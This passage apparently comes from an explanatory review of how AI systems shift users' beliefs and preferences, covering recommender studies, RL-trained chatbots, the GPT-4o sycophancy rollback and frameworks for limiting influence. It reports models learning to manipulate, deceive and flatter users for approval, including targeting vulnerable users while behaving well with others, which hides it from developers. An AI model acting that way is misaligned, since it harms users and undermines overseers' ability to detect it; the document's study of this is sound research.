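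The measure of how far a recommender had shifted someone was how much more she valued the items she chose than she would have with her natural preferences. If an item is worth 8 to her now and would otherwise have been worth 3, the difference of 5 counts against the recommender. By this measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences.

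The simulated users gave no ratings, so engagement stood in for approval. The penalised recommender still generated some engagement. The researchers point out that a system could completely overwrite a person's preferences and still look successful by ordinary engagement measures, as long as that person stayed engaged. Because the researchers also designed the rules by which users changed, the study shows that training can find and use such a weakness in users, but not that real people have it to the same degree.

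### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) did a similar experiment with language models. They used reinforcement learning to train the models on feedback such as a thumbs-up, again from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

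Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a manipulative reply gains 10 points of approval from a vulnerable user but loses 1 point with anyone else. Using it on everyone changes the average by 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.78 points, while using it only on vulnerable users raises the average by 0.2. Targeting vulnerable users also makes the manipulation harder to catch. A developer who reads 100 conversations with randomly chosen users has about a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

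The experiment measured the models' behavior, not changes in anyone's beliefs, feelings or preferences. Training rewarded the models for approval, and manipulation was a way to get more of it from the users it worked on. Because the users were simulated, the researchers decided who was vulnerable and to what, so the 2% figure is a setting of the experiment, not an estimate of how many real people are at risk.

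### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update had made the model more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

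The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. It completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

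So approval seems to have risen, although OpenAI gives no figure, and nobody measured any part of the users' cognitive state. The case also doesn't isolate the effect of training on approval, because the update included changes to the model's memory and data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

In its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also said that one default personality can't suit the preferences of 500 million weekly users. This is a reasonable point about tone, since some people like warmth and others find it irritating. But a wider choice of personalities wouldn't fix the more serious problems, such as when the chatbot inflames someone's anger or leads them to believe that a reckless plan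 is sound.

### Distorted beliefs and values in real conversations

The best evidence from actual use is more recent. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using a tool that protects users' privacy. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone worse off, and illustrate them with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

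- Her beliefs may become less accurate, for example if the AI system leads her to think that the forest is only degraded scrubland.
- Her value judgements may stop being her own, for example if she knows the facts but the system pressures her into ranking economic needs above the environment.
- Her actions may not express her values, for example if she asks the system to write her public comment and it doesn't say what she thinks.

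Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential for severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The system sometimes confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or called people it had never interacted with "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word.

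Sharma and colleagues tested whether people approve of such conversations by using a separate set that users had submitted with a rating. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, value judgements or actions.

They mostly measured potential, because a transcript rarely shows what someone believes or values afterwards. Wu and colleagues measured people's opinions before and after an AI response, but did not ask how much people liked it. So neither study directly shows that the people whose beliefs changed most gave the highest ratings. The higher approval could also have other causes. For example, people who ask about their relationships may be more likely to give a thumbs-up than people who ask about code, whatever the answer says.

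This objection applies less to another of the tests. Sharma and colleagues gave artificial prompts and possible responses to a preference model (another name for a reward model). Although its developers had trained it to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the higher score to the response with more potential for distortion. A system trained to get high scores from this model would not reliably learn to avoid such responses.

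Sharma and colleagues think the ratings may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but they allow that people may have a robust desire to defer to an AI system. A developer who used the preference-only model could accept the second explanation and let the system make more decisions for its users. But some users regretted sending messages the system had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". If such a user had given the draft a thumbs-up when she received it, the conversation would score well under final reward if the developer treated it as ending with the thumbs-up, and badly if the developer treated it as ending with the regret.

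## Tracking beliefs, feelings and preferences separately

A chatbot might flatter a student about her essay or criticise it honestly. The whole-state model counts both replies as influence, while the preference-only model counts neither. A separated model has different variables for beliefs, preferences and, in some versions, feelings, so it can distinguish the two replies. A developer can then forbid the chatbot from making the student's beliefs less accurate while still allowing it to change them in other ways.

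Researchers who correct for evaluators' false beliefs already separate beliefs from preferences, but they do so to learn what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran separate the two to limit how an AI system may change people.

### Five variables and five constraints

Kanwal and Tran describe the interaction between a person and an AI system with five variables, which can change at every step:

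- x is the state of the world, including the person's circumstances.
- v is her preferences.
- b is her beliefs about x.
- a is the system's action.
- m is the interaction design, meaning how the system presents information, frames options or asks for input.

Their own symbol for preferences is θ, which v replaces here to avoid confusion with the cognitive state.

Preferences have four layers in this model, and the layers can conflict. When Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, her short-term want is to stay there. She may also have a practical goal of running three times a week, think of herself as an active person, and value her health.

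Designers and institutions choose m, while training determines how the system chooses a. If a developer rewords a rating question between Monday and Friday, m has changed even if the chatbot's answers are the same. One transition rule covers the rest:

P(x′, v′, b′ | x, v, b, a, m)

An action can change someone's beliefs and preferences together, and Kanwal and Tran note that the two often depend on each other. The model has no separate variable for feelings. It treats urges driven by comfort, pleasure or relief as short-term wants, so it would probably represent a patient's fear as a want for reassurance.

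The system should improve the person's true well-being over the whole interaction, but it can only estimate this from what she says and does. It might raise its estimate by changing her, so Kanwal and Tran add five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

- **Inner coherence** limits how much the layers of her preferences disagree about what to do, added up over the interaction.
- **Reflective endorsement** limits how dissatisfied she is with the interaction by the standard of her preferences at the end.
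- **Bounded influence** limits how far her preferences move from where they would have been under a baseline policy, both at any one time and in total.
- **Epistemic integrity** requires that the expected error in any belief that affects her preferences never grows from one step to the next.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty** requires the system to keep more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants. This is the only one without a formula.

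The epistemic integrity constraint gives a sensible result for the essay. The student thinks it deserves 6 out of 10 when it deserves 4, so her error is 2. Flattery raises her estimate to 9 and her error to 5, which the constraint forbids. Honest criticism reduces her error to 0 and silence leaves it at 2, so the constraint allows both. If the chatbot then follows her ratings, 5 for criticism and 0 for silence, it will choose criticism. With the same numbers, a penalty on all influence never favoured criticism.

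The constraint works less well in other cases, because it limits the size of an error but not its direction. If a student thinks the same essay deserves 2 when it deserves 4, the chatbot could flatter her into thinking it deserves 6, and her error would be just as large. The formula also ignores what caused the error. If a friend is about to give her bad advice, her error may grow even though the chatbot did nothing to cause it. Taken literally, the formula would rule out any policy that fails to prevent this.

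Bounded influence has a different weakness, which is that it compares average preferences and so can miss changes that cancel out. It can detect a steady decline, such as when a user's liking for long articles would have stayed at 8 but falls by 0.5 a week because a recommender keeps showing her short videos. The gaps over four weeks are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5, and the developer can set a limit on this total. But if a recommender is equally likely to push a political moderate to either extreme, her average position stays in the middle and the measured influence is 0. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence, because it compares the probability of every possible sequence of cognitive states.

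Inner coherence doesn't determine which layer of preferences should change when they conflict. An assistant could resolve Diana's conflict by getting her to exercise or by persuading her that she isn't the active type. Reflective endorsement resembles final reward and would allow an assistant to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if he ended up pleased about it. Kanwal and Tran intend the constraints to work together, so a policy that passes one can still fail another.

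The framework is meant as a starting point and leaves much open, including how to measure the layers and how strict to make the limits. The baseline also depends on the setting. For an educational system, the right comparison may be a human tutor rather than no teaching.

### Trust, expectations and comfort in one hidden state

*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung et al., 2026) is closer to the whole-state model. A robot uses cues such as a person's words, face and posture to keep an estimate of one hidden state, which includes her trust, expectations, comfort and satisfaction. The robot receives one reward for progress on the task and another for her satisfaction. If her trust is falling, for example, it might slow down and explain its movements to repair the relationship.

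Satisfaction is risky to reward because it depends on what people expect. Suppose a robot can fetch 7 of the 10 items on a list, and falling short of the user's expectation counts double. If she expects 8, her satisfaction is −2. If the robot first persuades her to expect only 5, her satisfaction with the same work is 2. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that a robot might sometimes aim to exceed low expectations, though they also say that accurate expectations can be the right target. Under epistemic integrity, the robot could not persuade her to lower her expectation from 8 to 5, because this would increase her error from 1 to 2.

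They warn about the danger themselves and call it "influential inseparability". A robot that can improve someone's mental state can use the same means to worsen it. They think leaving this influence out of the model is more dangerous, since the robot may then manipulate people without any safeguard. One safeguard they suggest is limiting how quickly the robot may change a person's trust. To enforce this limit, a developer would have to measure trust separately from comfort and satisfaction, which would bring the framework closer to a separated model.

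In a preliminary study, researchers tested whether a robot's movements affect what people think of it. Students took turns watching a Boston Dynamics Spot robot and driving it to a goal by remote control. The researchers told each driver to drive either competently or incompetently, without defining these terms, and didn't tell the observers which. The instructions correlated with how competent people thought the driving was, at 0.69 for the observers and 0.78 for the drivers themselves (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one).

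So people can usually tell good driving from bad. The drivers knew their own instructions, which may explain their higher figure. A student controlled the robot, so the study doesn't show that a learning system can find ways to influence people. It measured only perceived competence, not trust, comfort or satisfaction. Perceived competence is a belief, and in this study it was mostly correct. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a robot can change what people want or make them trust it more than they should.

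### Bob and Diana

In the whole-state model, Bob's case is mathematically identical to that of Diana, whom an AI trainer can nudge from tired to energised. Carroll and colleagues use this to argue that no general rule can reliably give the right answer from the scores alone. If the right answers for Bob and Diana differed, any such rule would be wrong about one of them.

They assume different verdicts only for the sake of the argument, and in their own assessment they mark nudging Diana as hard to judge.

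The natural reply is that the model has left out whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but think that in practice it will be very hard to collect everything relevant. A separated model adds some of the missing information:

| | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | He comes to believe things that are false | No change |
| Feelings | He may become more suspicious or excited | She goes from tired to energised |
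| Fundamental preferences | They change if he would still want conspiracy theories after learning the truth | They need not change |

A rule against creating false beliefs would now stop the system from influencing Bob but still let it nudge Diana. However, the developer would need to know whether each person's beliefs, feelings or preferences had changed, and ratings alone often can't show this.

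### Scoring Bob under correct beliefs

Another way to use the separation is to score the system by how Bob would judge it if his beliefs were correct. In the original example, natural Bob gives inaction 10 and conspiracy theories −100, while influenced Bob gives conspiracy theories 100. Over three steps, the totals depend on what changed in him:

| What changed | Conspiracy theories throughout | Doing nothing throughout |
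|---|---|---|
| Only a belief, with behaviour scored under correct beliefs | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 30 |
| His taste | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

If only a belief changed, planning over more steps never makes the influence worthwhile, because each extra step subtracts another 100. But if his taste changed, correcting his beliefs leaves the original incentive in place.

The total of −300 is based on the assumption that a correctly informed Bob would judge the videos as natural Bob did. But natural Bob may have false beliefs too. He might object so strongly because he thinks everyone who watches such videos loses their friends. With correct beliefs, he might give them −20 instead of −100, for a total of −60 over three steps. The verdict is the same in this case, but it might not be if his original objection was based entirely on a false belief.

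In practice, Bob's beliefs and tastes may both change. Suppose that after learning the truth, influenced Bob would still give the videos 20 per step because he enjoys them as stories. Over three steps, showing them would earn −100 + 20 + 20 = −60, so the system should leave him alone. Over 13 steps, it would earn −100 + 12 × 20 = 140, compared with 130 for doing nothing. If Bob keeps even a mild taste for the videos, a system that plans far enough ahead can still earn more by influencing him.

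Correcting beliefs also reduces the number of vetoes under ParetoUD, which can reject a policy based on the standard of any single reachable state. In the whole-state model, influenced Bob's anger was enough to rule out an article about how conspiracy theories spread. If he differs from natural Bob only in his beliefs, correcting them gives both the same standard, and by that standard the article is better than no article.

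Diana has no false belief to correct, so the developer still has to choose between the standard she has when tired and the one she has when energised. By the first, three nudges are worth −300 and three steps of being left alone are worth 30. By the second, the nudges are worth 300 and being left alone is worth −300.

### Deciding which beliefs are correct and which feelings count

Bob's example stipulates that the theories are false, which makes it easy to say what he would think under correct beliefs. In a real system, someone has to decide which beliefs are false. Kanwal and Tran limit epistemic integrity to factual errors, so it doesn't apply to moral disagreements, and they advise caution where there is little reliable evidence.

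Forecasts are among the easier beliefs to check. Kanwal and Tran mention one standard measure, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave rain a 70% chance on a dry day scores 0.49, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.01. But a person who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads scores 0.25 every time, although there is nothing wrong with her belief. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to distinguish uncertainty that evidence could reduce from uncertainty due to chance.

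Other beliefs are harder to check. If a chatbot tells a user that her partner is manipulative, later events may never show whether this was true, and "manipulative" combines a factual claim with a moral one. The remedy could also harm the user if the developer is mistaken. If Bob were right about a cover-up and the developer thought he was wrong, the system would get credit for talking him out of a true belief.

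Feelings may be neither correct nor incorrect. Fear can be out of proportion to a danger, but neither Diana's tiredness nor her later energy is a mistake. A developer could ask her in advance, when she is neither exhausted nor fresh from a run, whether she wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired. This would respect her autonomy better than choosing for her, but people often predict badly how they will feel in another state. The DR-MDP also can't directly represent such a wish, because its reward functions score actions and external events, but not moves from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation.

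### When a false belief becomes a taste

Beliefs and tastes can also change each other. Kanwal and Tran cite their own earlier research, in which correcting students' inaccurate folk theories changed their educational preferences, so those preferences were at least partly derived from beliefs. But they also review research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. A choice based on a false belief could therefore leave someone with a preference that no longer depends on that belief.

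This lets the system get around scoring under correct beliefs. Suppose the system deceives Bob at the first step, and he watches the videos because he thinks they are true. By the second step he has come to enjoy them for their own sake, and the system tells him the truth. His beliefs are now correct, and he still gives the videos 100 a step. The total over three steps is again 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone, so the system scores higher by deceiving him briefly. Epistemic integrity would prevent this, because it forbids the false belief at the first step even if the system corrects it later.

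A system can also manipulate a user's tastes without giving her any false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran describe a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and shows a user more and more short, stimulating content. Her attention span may shrink until she stops enjoying anything longer. She may fully understand what is happening, so neither scoring under correct beliefs nor epistemic integrity would help her.

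Bounded influence would limit how far her tastes could move from what they would have been under the baseline policy. But Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention doesn't work for someone whose preferences are already becoming harmful, as in addiction. To help her, the system may have to move her preferences far from where they would otherwise have gone. It then needs a standard for which changes are good for her, or at least acceptable.

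### Ideal observers, informed preferences and legitimate change

Ideal-observer theory offers one such standard. On this view, to call something right or good is to say how an ideal observer would react to it. The philosopher Jason Kawall describes Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) as perhaps the best-known explicit defence of the theory. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact and can perceive or imagine everything vividly. A developer could ask whether this observer would approve of nudging Diana or of showing Bob the videos.

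The main objection is that nobody can know what such an observer would think. It is hard to imagine knowing everything, and harder to work out how one would then react. Developers who tried might attribute their own opinions to the observer. Philosophers also disagree about whether an ideal judge should have feelings. Jonathan Harrison's related theory requires the judge to be dispassionate. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, favors a passionate judge, arguing that passion motivates action and keeps ethical decisions within human grasp. A developer would have to take a side in this dispute before deciding which of Diana's feelings should count.

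Informed preferences are a less demanding standard. They are what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Carroll and colleagues say that reward learning methods that try to remove cognitive biases might count as attempts to recover these preferences. The standard allows for individual differences, since two well-informed people can still want different things. It also leads to the expected verdict on Bob if only his beliefs changed.

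However, learning the facts may not remove a taste that someone acquired through manipulation. If Bob has come to love conspiracy theories as entertainment, he may still love them after he learns that they are false. The relevant facts arguably include how he acquired the taste, and some people would reject a taste once they knew it came from manipulation. Others would be grateful for their new hobby, so the result of the manipulation would match their informed preferences.

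Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, instead asks how a change of values came about. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on the process, not on whether the new value is good. She suggests that an important part of legitimacy is self-determination, which includes being able to slow, stop or redirect the change as it happens.

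Her examples are all about people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, and spends weeks listening attentively until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a jazz-worshipping cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. They end up with the same taste, but only Daniel was in control of how he got it. By this standard, Diana's nudges look legitimate if she installed the trainer to help her exercise and can switch it off. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist looks illegitimate if the system misled him and he never had a real chance to stop.

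The main objection is that self-determination doesn't settle enough cases, and Ammann accepts that her account is incomplete. Parenthood can transform what someone cares about, and a new parent can't simply stop the process, yet we don't usually consider the change illegitimate. Being free to stop may not be enough either, if the process gradually removes the desire to stop. In Ammann's third example, Finley had no particular interest in jazz until a recommender kept suggesting videos about it, and a few weeks later was obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the recommender may have exploited a tendency towards compulsive viewing. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, though it is much closer than Elsa's to the cases that developers of recommender systems have to judge.
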